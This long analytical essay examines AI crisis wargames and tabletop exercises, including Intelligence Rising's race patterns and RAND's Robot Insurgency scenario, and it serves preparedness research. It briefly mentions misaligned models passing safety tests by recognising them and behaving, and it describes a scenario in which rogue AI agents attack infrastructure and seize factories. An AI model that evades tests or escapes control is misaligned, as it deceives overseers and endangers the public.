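With the last kind of key, a marker scores the player's explanation of the choice rather than the choice itself. The marker looks at what information the player wanted, whether they foresaw what rivals would do, and whether the plan would still work if something unexpected happened, all of which are harder to mark than they look.

Wanting information is the easiest to fake. Sullivan and colleagues advise test writers to avoid situations where "get more information" is the best response, because everyone can see that it's a good idea. But in an AI crisis, it often is the best response. Suppose the player in the laboratory example believes *p* = 0.30 and could run a perfect test for misalignment before deciding. They would continue if the model passed and seek a halt if it failed, so the risk would fall from 0.144 to 0.3 × 0.144, or about 0.043. This is a far bigger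 gain than the 0.006 difference between pausing and seeking a halt.

A weaker test may not help the player decide. Suppose it never fails a safe model but catches only half of the misaligned ones, perhaps because the others recognise the test and behave. After a pass, the chance of misalignment drops from 0.30 to 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. That is still above the 0.144 threshold, so the player should seek the halt. Neither result could change the decision, even though asking for the test sounds diligent. A marker should therefore ask what the player would do after each possible result, and give credit for the test only if those actions differ.

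Foreseeing what rivals will do matters just as much. A player who forgets that a failed halt helps the rival will leave the rival's chance of taking the lead at 0.5 and calculate a risk of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09. By this calculation, asking for a halt is always better than pausing, however unlikely the rival is to agree. A marker would see the mistake in the player's written explanation, but might rate the choice as excellent without it.

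To see whether a plan survives surprises, the marker can change the scenario and ask again. Governments and think tanks test their own policies in a similar way. CFG's *AI Preparedness* offers twenty policy options meant to hold up across all five of the think tank's AI scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) serves a similar purpose. It advises departments to ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

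But rewarding plans that hold up in every case is a choice about values. In the table above, pausing carries a risk of 0.15 in every column, while each of the other two options carries a higher risk in at least one. A marker who cares most about the worst case would pick pausing, even though it is the best option in only one of the three columns.

A high score for reasoning shows that the player considered what the marker thought important, but not that their decision was safe. People who write well will probably also score higher. The reasoning key is still the most useful one for teaching, because the marker can point to a specific thing the player missed. The marker can also give credit for a good response that the author never listed.

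### Following a policy through a scenario

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies the same kind of questioning to whole policies. The group, which wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, challenges anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already made the moves that serve their interests. If a treaty works only because a country passes up an easy chance to cheat, the writer has to explain why the country doesn't take it.

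One of its examples is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In the story, an American company is using a possibly misaligned model to speed up its research fiftyfold, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the model if it carries on, but it gives up its lead if it stops. The liability law may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to settle this choice.

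The best evidence for the method is that it helped the group find a gap in its own plan, as a tabletop exercise can. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outdo the best human programmers. While writing the story, it realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. So it went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its policy priorities to match.

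Being able to write a plausible story in which a policy succeeds proves much less than being unable to, because a writer who wants the policy to succeed can usually add some good luck. The AI Futures Project treats such a story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The group suggests that people with smaller proposals ask how far their story had to depart from the most likely future before the proposal made a difference. It also warns that great detail can make a story seem more likely than it is.

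An obvious objection is that the scenario may be implausible. A supporter of liability law might say that the real danger is criminals misusing AI, in which case there would still be courts to award damages and companies to pay them. The group accepts this and replies that the two sides can now argue about which future is likelier. That reply is reasonable, but it means that a policy can be said to fail only in a particular scenario.

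The objection is stronger when the policy passes. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, follows the group's own recommendation to 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, open their AI research to each other and delay superintelligence by about a decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the text, explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country acts naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves its own interests.

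In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a stress test can't simply assume the political change on which the policy depends. He argues that the concessions that would attract China are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. He also reports the authors' own odds: a 3% to 15% chance that Plan A happens, and about a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or is badly weakened within ten years. Together, these odds imply a 2% to 8% chance that a deal is made and still working a decade later. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog had similarly objected that scenario writers often assume someone has the authority to pause, inspect or enforce without saying who.

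The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers that a future with some unlikely events is more likely than one with none. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance will all happen only about 11% of the time, so any detailed story is improbable as a whole. The steps that matter are the ones the plan can't do without, and readers of *Plan A* have had trouble identifying them. A commenter in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* couldn't work out which parts were predictions and which were hopes.

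Friedman is right that *Plan A* provides no evidence that the two governments would sign. But a stress test can assume that they do, as long as the assumption is explicit and the conclusion is only that the deal would work *if* signed. Whether to recommend seeking a deal is a separate question, which low odds don't settle. In the laboratory example, seeking a halt with a 10% chance of success carries a risk of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, which is much worse than pausing. If a failed attempt didn't help the rival, the risk would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135, and the attempt would be worth making.

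## What do players do in simulated AI races?

In the laboratory example, the designer had to guess how the rival would respond to a pause. In Intelligence Rising, the longest-running exercise about an AI race, other people play the rival. Four teams spend about four hours racing to build an AI that would transform the world, though they can also try to stop the race. The teams usually represent the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country.

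CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre where Shahar Avin developed the game, lists the game's first purpose as making such AI and its risks feel more plausible. The results should be read with this in mind, because one way to make an outcome feel plausible is to design a game in which it usually happens.

### How a turn works

Each turn represents two years. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that explain the rules to players, a turn takes about 30 minutes and a game lasts four to six turns. Every team has scores for military strength ("hard power"), influence ("soft power"), hacking ability ("cyber power") and budget, as well as a supply of AI researchers. A turn goes like this:

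1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. It must make at least one public, but may reveal the other only to the facilitator.
3. Each team assigns its researchers to projects, which it can also keep secret.
4. Once every team has committed itself without seeing the others' choices, the facilitator resolves all the actions together and describes the new state of the world.

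The facilitator rolls six-sided dice for uncertain actions, and a five or a six counts as a success. In the version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, a research project got one die for each unit of researchers. If a single success is enough, a project with one unit succeeds a third of the time and a project with four succeeds about 80% of the time (1 − (2/3)^4), so teams have good reason to collect researchers.

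Those researchers work through a *technology tree*, a chart of which discoveries lead to others. The online version has one lane for language and another for AI that learns by acting in an environment. A general language model, for example, is an early discovery that attracts more researchers. It leads to both a product, which adds to the budget, and automated propaganda, which adds to soft power. Many advances also have harmful side effects, which lower a shared score for global stability unless someone deals with them.

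At the top of the tree is *radically transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either AGI that pursues goals of its own or a large collection of narrower AI services. A team wins by developing either form safely, or by getting three points ahead of everyone else in one of its four scores and holding the lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety work.

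The slides list ways for one team to win and ways for everyone to lose, but no way for everyone to win. Suppose the United States has negotiated a treaty against advanced AI research, and China then takes a three-point lead in cyber power. China will win next turn unless somebody catches up. The American team could let its technology company break the treaty and develop a cyber weapon, which would block China but might restart the race. An American player who would much rather lose to China than see everyone lose should probably keep the treaty, even though that means giving up on winning.

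### What changes when players get a list

The earliest version had almost none of these rules. Avin and colleagues tried it with groups of three to 70 people, who chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of in the time available. They asked players to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one action in ten was meant to be one the player thought only 10% likely. One session ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and most people content because of services such as a universal basic income. Somebody had built AGI, and sources put the chance that it was safe at between 25% and 75%.

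Free play covered subjects from espionage to religion, but the sessions had so little in common that Avin and colleagues struggled to identify patterns. Fixed roles, scores and technologies made the games easier to compare. CSER says these features also let a wider range of people take part fully and let less expert facilitators run the game.

The list of technologies caused a new problem because it overwhelmed players with options. Some picked at random, some took the first that seemed good enough, and others headed straight for one distant technology. A few invented products or founded organisations that weren't on the list. Avin and colleagues suspect that real decision makers would also struggle if AI progress opened up many possibilities at once. That may be true, but governments have advisers and more time than the half hour players had. The designers later simplified the technology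 tree.

Policy actions remained open-ended until 2023, when the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into governing advanced AI. Players can now find policies they had never heard of, but researchers can no longer tell whether a player would have thought of a policy without the tree.

### Twelve patterns in 43 games

The main evidence about how people play comes from the journal version of the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, published in *Futures* in February 2025. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. It leaves out games that used the policy tree, so the players it covers chose research from a list but invented their own policies.

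Three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, separately wrote down what they had noticed. They then grouped their notes in a session led by Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated. They ended up with twelve recurring patterns. Six of these concern the race itself and how companies and governments handle it. The other six are narrower, and each has an obvious link to a rule or to a facilitator's ruling:

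| Pattern | What players did | What in the game encouraged it |
|---|---|---|
| Several winners at once | More than one team often finished transformative AI on the last turn | Teams advance along the same tree, and published discoveries help everyone |
| Taiwan | China sometimes blockaded or invaded it, which mattered but rarely decided the game | Computer chips are part of a team's research capacity |
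| American elections | US teams spent actions on getting re-elected, and a new president often dropped earlier agreements | An election every two turns, settled by dice |
| Autonomous weapons | The US government asked companies to build them, and companies often agreed in return for resources | The weapons are on the technology tree |
| Hoarding | Teams competed for researchers, data and chips | More capacity means faster research |
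| Supply shocks | Cutting off chips slowed AI and spread mistrust, but did not stop AI | The facilitator decides how much capacity a team loses |

### Racing, and attacking the leader

When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In most games, governments joined the race by funding or backing a company, and in a large minority the two states competed directly. Cautious agreements were rare, and negotiations that began near the end of a game usually ran out of time.

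In "quite a few games", the state in second place and its allied company attacked the leader to stop it from finishing transformative AI. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, war never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to deploy AI hastily.

Nobody told players to attack, but the rules left the runner-up with little to lose, because a rival's safe success would end its chances. The facilitators think a real state might reason similarly and see a rival's transformative AI as a threat to its existence. They concluded that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees the loser's independence, which teams in the games had to negotiate themselves. A runner-up that believed such a guarantee would have much less reason to attack. Over the years, the facilitators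 also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western states kept their autonomy.

### Promising safety and deploying anyway

Company teams spent much time telling both governments how important AI safety was, but mostly assigned their own researchers to speeding up progress. They either left safety until the very end or tried to get governments to share the cost.

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns. The facilitators report that no team took it, although many players already knew about these dangers. Teams did sometimes agree to pause earlier, which often prevented a catastrophe.

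How much of this is due to the rules? Suppose a team's AI has a 70% chance of being safe today and would have a 90% chance after another turn of safety work. A rival has a 50% chance of deploying this turn, and its AI is also 70% likely to be safe. If the team deploys now, the chance that nobody releases an unsafe system is

0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.595.

If it waits, and a safe deployment by the rival ends the game, that chance becomes

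0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80.

Waiting is clearly better for the world, so a player trying to avoid disaster should wait, but a player trying to win should deploy now. A team that waits wins only if the rival also holds off and the team's own AI then proves safe, which happens 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time. A team that deploys now wins or shares a win 59.5% of the time.

On the last turn, a player who wants to win has even less reason to wait, because there won't be another turn. Several teams often reached transformative AI on that turn, so the end of the session may explain part of the result. A facilitator could test this by hiding which turn is the last, or by scoring teams mainly on whether the world survives. If players still never waited, the finding would be much stronger.

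Like the players, a real company may expect a large reward for finishing first, and its executives may believe that a rival is about to deploy. The games still suggest that knowing about a danger doesn't stop people from risking it when they are competing for a prize. But we can't use them to estimate how often a real company would wait, since its executives would be risking their own lives and could keep working on safety the following week.

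### Stealing the model

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the theft of weights or research secrets as one of the most common events across all the games. A team could spend years building a lead and discover near the end that a rival had copied its work.

Theft was especially attractive when one side led in research and the other in hacking, a situation that arose surprisingly often late in the game. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their cyber power in defence and still lost when the attacker got a lucky roll. A theft on the last turn could leave both sides able to deploy at once.

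Secret moves also made deception easy. In most games, teams condemned underhand behaviour in public while doing it in private, for example by signing a treaty against advanced research and then continuing the research in secret. The facilitators noticed that building up military force was often less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because rivals could see military force and respond to it.

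The frequency of theft in these games is weak evidence of how common it would be in a real race, since the rules give every team a hacking score, a secret action and a reason to use both. But the warning about security holds however often teams steal. If a single successful theft can wipe out a lead, a company that relies on its lead to give it time for safety work could lose that time.

### National blocs and deals from above

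The Chinese government and company teams often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The American government usually had to offer its companies favours, such as lighter regulation, to win their cooperation, and American companies hid moves from their government much more often than Chinese companies did.

The teams are two states and one company from each, so the obvious alliances are between each state and its own company. This choice of teams leaves out all other actors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that early free-form games included other actors, who had few useful moves and seldom changed the outcome. That is a reasonable excuse for a four-hour game, but the facilitator decided what those moves achieved, so the result partly reflects a belief that only a few actors matter.

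Governments initiated most of the cooperation, usually late in the game, by setting up joint ventures with companies or taking them over. The study treats full nationalisation as acceptable in China but not in the West. But in the example it gives, an American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass an additional check representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The facilitators had good reasons to expect such opposition, but they added the check themselves, so they can't count it as something they learned from the players.

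International agreements to slow down or share development appeared in only a few games, and teams often broke them. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would comply or try to cheat, and made cheating harder if the teams had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with many researchers cheated. The question may have given some players the idea of cheating, though it also let teams cheat without having to invent a method.

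Games ended best when players agreed early on the danger, spent years building trust and made a treaty with strong verification. Even then, the facilitator usually rolled a die to decide whether the AI was safe. In almost every game, at least one player advocated for AI safety. The facilitators thought these players might be expressing their own views or cynically trying to gain soft power.

### Governments that react too late

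Government teams mostly dealt with problems that AI had already caused. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies automated large numbers of jobs or got close to transformative AI. Global stability started at seven out of ten and could fall to two or three by the fourth turn. Teams that took strong action on safety early sometimes lost interest later.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues built much of this behavior into the game. They say they designed it so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted first. A government gets only two policy actions every two simulated years, or eight to twelve in a game of four to six turns, which covers about a decade. The designers chose this limit to make attention scarce. Real governments are slow, but they can run a chip policy, an election campaign and a safety institute at the same time.

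The rules don't explain why players so rarely used their few actions pre-emptively, even though they could propose anything. The facilitators blame a lack of creativity and suggest that governments need outside experts early on. Comparing games with and without the policy tree could test that explanation, and would be more useful than running another 43 games of the same kind. If government teams act earlier when they can see a list of good policies, they were short of ideas. If they still react late, the scarcity of actions or the pressure to compete is the more likely cause.

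### The designers were also the referees

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped to design the game, decided what happened in it and then wrote the study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this let the three facilitators push stories in particular directions, whether they meant to or not. The facilitators also differed over how to judge matters such as nationalisation and the safety of an advanced AI. They regularly discussed their games, so their final agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three strangers would be.

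The written record is thin. Facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote a client report for about a quarter of them. For many games they had to rely mainly on memory, sometimes after more than three years, and people tend to remember dramatic events such as a simulated nuclear war better than routine regulation.

Facilitators used the forms to rate how strongly each of eleven themes had featured, including espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Several of these themes reappear among the twelve patterns, perhaps because they were common or because the form led facilitators to look for them. The study mostly gives frequencies in words such as "often" and "usually". Publishing the ratings from the 17 forms would at least let readers see how many games featured each theme, and how strongly.

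In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many people in that movement already worry about AI catastrophe. Four games were for AI companies. The study's breakdown of clients has no category for governments, although the *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, lists government policy teams among its clients.

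No game took place in China, so mostly Europeans and Americans played the Chinese leaders in these races. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and often as more predictable. This is some evidence of how Westerners interested in AI imagine China, but very little evidence of what Beijing would do. The same caution applies to American politics. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Gruetzemacher calls the race very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, but the study reports that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

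Running more games would not fix this. Suppose 40 teams had the chance to delay deployment and none did. If those were independent trials, we could be 95% confident that the true rate of delay was below about 7%. But that would be the rate among similar players under the same rules and with the same referees, not among the heads of AI companies.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend the study on several grounds. The facilitators made their lists independently, and Saeri reminded each of them only of their own games. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expert knowledge, which should have made the actions more realistic. They also note that the game's deliberately accelerated AI timeline turned out closer to reality than they had expected. They present the exercise mainly as a teaching game that can also explore plausible futures, and ask other teams to build their own games so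 that people can compare results.

The last point is the most convincing. Expert players may know which actions are possible, but they also arrive with similar theories about how an AI race would go, so a game with an accurate technology tree can still get the politics wrong. Even a biased set of games can reveal gaps in plans. For example, the study recommends that governments think through nationalisation early so that they don't improvise it in a crisis. But the games are poor evidence of how often companies would neglect safety, so they give little support to the claim that companies generally will.

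### Later games and a film

By June 2024 Technology Strategy Roleplay had run two "high-stakes" games for people from industry, government and civil society, and had scheduled a third for July. It planned a joint publication on them by the end of the year. It was also preparing a paper on how the game affects players' attitudes, and the 2025 study still described that paper as forthcoming.

The most visible later result is a documentary. Technology Strategy Roleplay had agreed to provide up to £200,000 to the company Nice Light for a film based on its approach, and Cineuropa's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) credits Nice Light with a film of the same name. The British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), a catalogue entry for the film, names Marc Warner, the head of an AI company, as the designer of its wargame. The filmed game probably grew out of the same project but may not follow the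 rules described above.

The film's players are prominent figures in politics, military strategy, philosophy and technology. In *Intelligence Rising*, a review of the film, Rubashevska (2026) found their behaviour familiar: the Europeans tended to express "deep concern" without doing much, while the Americans spoke of democracy and created profitable conditions for corporations. She also objects that the players knew throughout that they were on camera. Her review is one critic's impression of a game edited down to 75 minutes, but it resembles the facilitators' picture of slow governments and powerful companies. The players may have been showing how such governments behave, or they may have been acting as the audience expected those governments to act.

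## What do officials and companies rehearse in AI crisis exercises?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise in the Day After AGI series, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who meet to recommend a course of action to the president. The exercise covers a single week, and nobody in it can win. Intelligence Rising, by contrast, covers about a decade of an AI race in four hours.

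*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that 10 to 16 people can play without preparing. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players and takes questions. The players then assess what the crisis means for national security, discuss courses of action that their staffs have supposedly drawn up, and recommend something to the president. In the second turn, the news changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. At the end, they review their first recommendation. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it.

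Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate any real official. The game has no dice, scores or opposing teams. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND's analysts later search the notes for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks" (plans written in advance) that someone should prepare.

The designers write both turns beforehand, so the scenario doesn't branch. A group that recommends threatening China in the first turn gets the same second turn as one that recommends calling Beijing for help.

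### A cyberattack with no known author

The first turn opens with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. A huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The government is considering shutting down digital systems to contain the damage and taking military action against states that may be involved.

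A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They haven't communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a different group each time:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
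| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had a government background, and 11 of those 17 were in the last run. The 17 included former deputy secretaries and current staff from the defence, foreign, finance and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks. In the third run, junior analysts filled nine of the 12 places, so that run is mostly evidence of what young policy researchers think a cabinet should do.

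### Why the culprit mattered so much

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

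Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The first conflicts most clearly with the other two, since the United States can hardly mobilise against China while asking it to open its networks to a joint defence. A coalition against terrorists and a joint defence against a rogue AI look easier to combine, because both need China's cooperation.

Acting against the most likely culprit could be a serious mistake. Suppose a player thinks there is a 60% chance that China is responsible. Mobilising against an innocent China would do 30 units of harm, because the real attacker would keep spreading while two nuclear powers prepared for war. Cooperating with a guilty China would do 10 units. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 30 = 12 from mobilising and 0.6 × 10 = 6 from cooperating. The player should cooperate even though China is the leading suspect, and should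 mobilise only if the chance of its guilt is above 75%. If the two harms were swapped, the threshold would be 25%. Two players who agree about the evidence could therefore give opposite advice because they weigh the harms differently.

Players also said that fear of further attacks would push them to act more aggressively. That fear would be greatest in the first days, when the government would know least about whom to act against.

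Some groups looked for actions that would make sense whoever was to blame. They called these "no-regret" options:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised;
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

The name is slightly misleading, because these actions make sense whoever or whatever is responsible but can still do harm. Cutting off a data centre could also cut off the hospitals and banks that use it, and players admitted that they didn't know how much economic and social harm their emergency measures would do. Some players in every run also expected to need AI for their own defence, and that AI might be running in one of the data centres they had just isolated.

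### What the players found missing

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities that players wanted and didn't think the government had:

| Capability | What players wanted it for | Runs that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown | Switching off infected or vulnerable machines without switching off everything | All four |
| Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks | Tracing the agents to an owner, and telling an accident from an attack | All four |
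| Deterrence | Discouraging other states from exploiting the crisis | Not stated |
| Counterattack | Fighting the agents, by means ranging from isolating a data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons | All four |
| Secure communications | Coordinating when the agents may have compromised ordinary networks | One |
| Backup systems | Restoring finance, food supply and health care | All four |
| A back channel to China | Coordinating against a rogue AI | All four |

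In the second turn, all four groups recommended working with companies, foreign governments and civil society on a large scale, but only one pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the networks they would need to do this. Counting how many groups mentioned each need is a poor way to find gaps, because it would rank secure communications last even though several of the other plans depend on them.

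The longer players discussed the targeted shutdown, the more questions they had. They didn't know which machines were at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many of the robots might be imports, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. Some players thought the off switch would have to be a physical part of the machine, since an attacker who controlled the software could disable any other kind. In two runs, players also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

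The playbooks they asked for covered shutdowns, diplomacy, continued AI research during an attack, rules for fighting an AI, and messages to the public. Both groups that discussed public messaging disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that people might smash equipment the government needed to end the crisis.

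These are gaps that players believed existed, and somebody still has to check them. A junior analyst may not know about a classified programme, and an official may not know what another department has prepared. But the gaps are easy to check. Someone with the right clearance could find out with a few phone calls whether the United States has an agreed channel to Beijing for this purpose. RAND's rule is that the scenario's world is much like today's, so a plan that would be missing in the game is probably missing now.

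### Why this can't show which policy is best

Players recommend a policy but never find out whether it works. The second turn is scripted in advance, and no referee or model estimates how many people would have died under each plan, so four groups could agree on a counterattack that would have failed.

Smith and colleagues defer judgements about the best policy until they have enough runs of a scenario to identify trends. But even if 90 groups out of 100 chose to isolate the data centres, we would not know whether isolating them stops the agents. To find out, RAND would need technical tests or at least an explicit model of how the agents spread.

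Comparisons between the runs are also unreliable, because the players changed and RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action as it went along, to sharpen the discussion. Revising a confusing briefing is good practice when the aim is to find gaps, but it makes the runs harder to compare. If the officials in the fourth run had been quicker to suspect a rogue AI than the junior analysts in the third, the cause could have been their experience, a reworded briefing or one persuasive participant. With only one group of each kind, nobody could tell which.

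RAND's plans for future runs could partly fix this. RAND may give some players the rapid attribution they asked for, or a scenario in which the country has already protected its infrastructure. By randomly assigning similar groups to play with or without attribution, and changing nothing else, it could find out whether the capability alters decisions, which would be well worth knowing before the government pays for it. Players might, for example, distrust the attribution and argue about China anyway.

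### Do RAND's other scenarios agree?

According to Girven, the purpose of the series is preparedness rather than prediction, and by October 2025 it had nine scenarios and players had spent a total of more than 1,400 hours on it. RAND's other reports identify the same gaps in what governments know but recommend different responses.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players first learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Across six runs, players who thought the first country with AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedure. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some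 of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

In Two Moonshots, as in Robot Insurgency, advice depended on facts that nobody in the room could establish. But the Robot Insurgency groups all ended up wanting to work with China, while the Two Moonshots players stayed divided. The scripts probably explain much of the difference. The second turn of Robot Insurgency clears China and gives both countries a common enemy, but Two Moonshots never establishes whether coming first would matter.

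The virus scenario has had more players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 people. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI transforms the biological threat or merely adds to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which is closer to a true no-regret measure than anything in Robot Insurgency because it would also help against natural diseases.

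*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on the largest set of runs, 26 games in which advanced AI severely disrupts the economy. The players had to prepare for a period when the economy, public trust in institutions and technical control of AI might all fail.

In the three sessions that Shamir and colleagues ran, European officials faced criminals who were using an AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, a complication that the American scenarios leave out. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the government lost what leverage it had.

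These officials spent much of their time debating whether they were in a crisis, and afterwards wanted thresholds agreed in advance. The Robot Insurgency players had less need to debate this because their first briefing reported 26 deaths. The European scenario may be more realistic in this respect, since a real crisis could begin with a slow rise in ordinary crime.

The Europeans also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. The Two Moonshots players had no quick way to check a company's claim to have built AGI, and the Robot Insurgency players thought the government might need AI companies to help it analyse the rogue agents. This dependence on companies is the most consistent finding in the series. The exercises share a method and several of the reports share authors, so their results aren't fully independent. An exercise designed to reveal missing capabilities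 will also nearly always find some. Still, the finding appeared in three quite different scenarios and on both sides of the Atlantic, so it probably isn't the result of how one scenario was written.

### Exercises outside RAND

Other organisations ran similar exercises that spring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one held in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium. The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and then the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and some played China, a role nobody plays in Robot Insurgency.

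One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The institute concluded that current ways of responding to crises may be too slow for AI. Its account doesn't report what the teams decided, so the evidence for that conclusion is one session and one quoted reaction. Huang also thought it impossible to write a plan that covered every contingency, whereas RAND's players asked for a detailed response plan. The two views are compatible if governments prepare what many crises require, such as secure communications and a list of whom to call, and leave the rest open.

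That spring, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI co-hosted a full-day exercise with participants from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on it.

### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies seem to be preparing for a different part of the crisis, the backlash that follows it. Curi (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen if the public and politicians turned on them after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water, a scenario close to the first turn of RAND's exercise. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to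 12 months.

Futurism picked up the story the same day in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026), which named only OpenAI in its headline and compared the exercises to Pentagon war games. OpenAI confirmed much less, telling Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and don't treat them as inevitable. It didn't mention a revolt, and Anthropic declined to comment. These discussions sound more like tabletop exercises than wargames, and the claim that they include a public revolt rests on Axios's reporting.

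The planners reportedly assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down, but would struggle because the economy depends on AI investment and because anyone can already download capable models. Most of the effort goes into educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws politicians propose after a disaster. This is sensible preparation for a company, but it does little to help an official who needs to know within the hour which systems to switch off. A short news story about private meetings will leave a lot out, so the companies may rehearse that decision too.

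The think tank CSIS also ran a cyber crisis exercise for members of two House committees on 21 July 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the members played the US government against an AI agent playing the Chinese government.

RAND's players noticed a dependence on companies, which suggests that officials and companies should rehearse together. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five more RAND exercises, recommends that AI developers set up formal routes for escalating a problem. An exercise could test such a route by having officials ask a company for its records of a runaway model and timing the reply. The US Army has already brought technology companies into a half-day exercise (DVIDS, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*), but it asked them which existing AI products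 could help defend Army networks, an easier test than asking them to help stop one of their own products.

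## How far do the designers' assumptions decide the ending?

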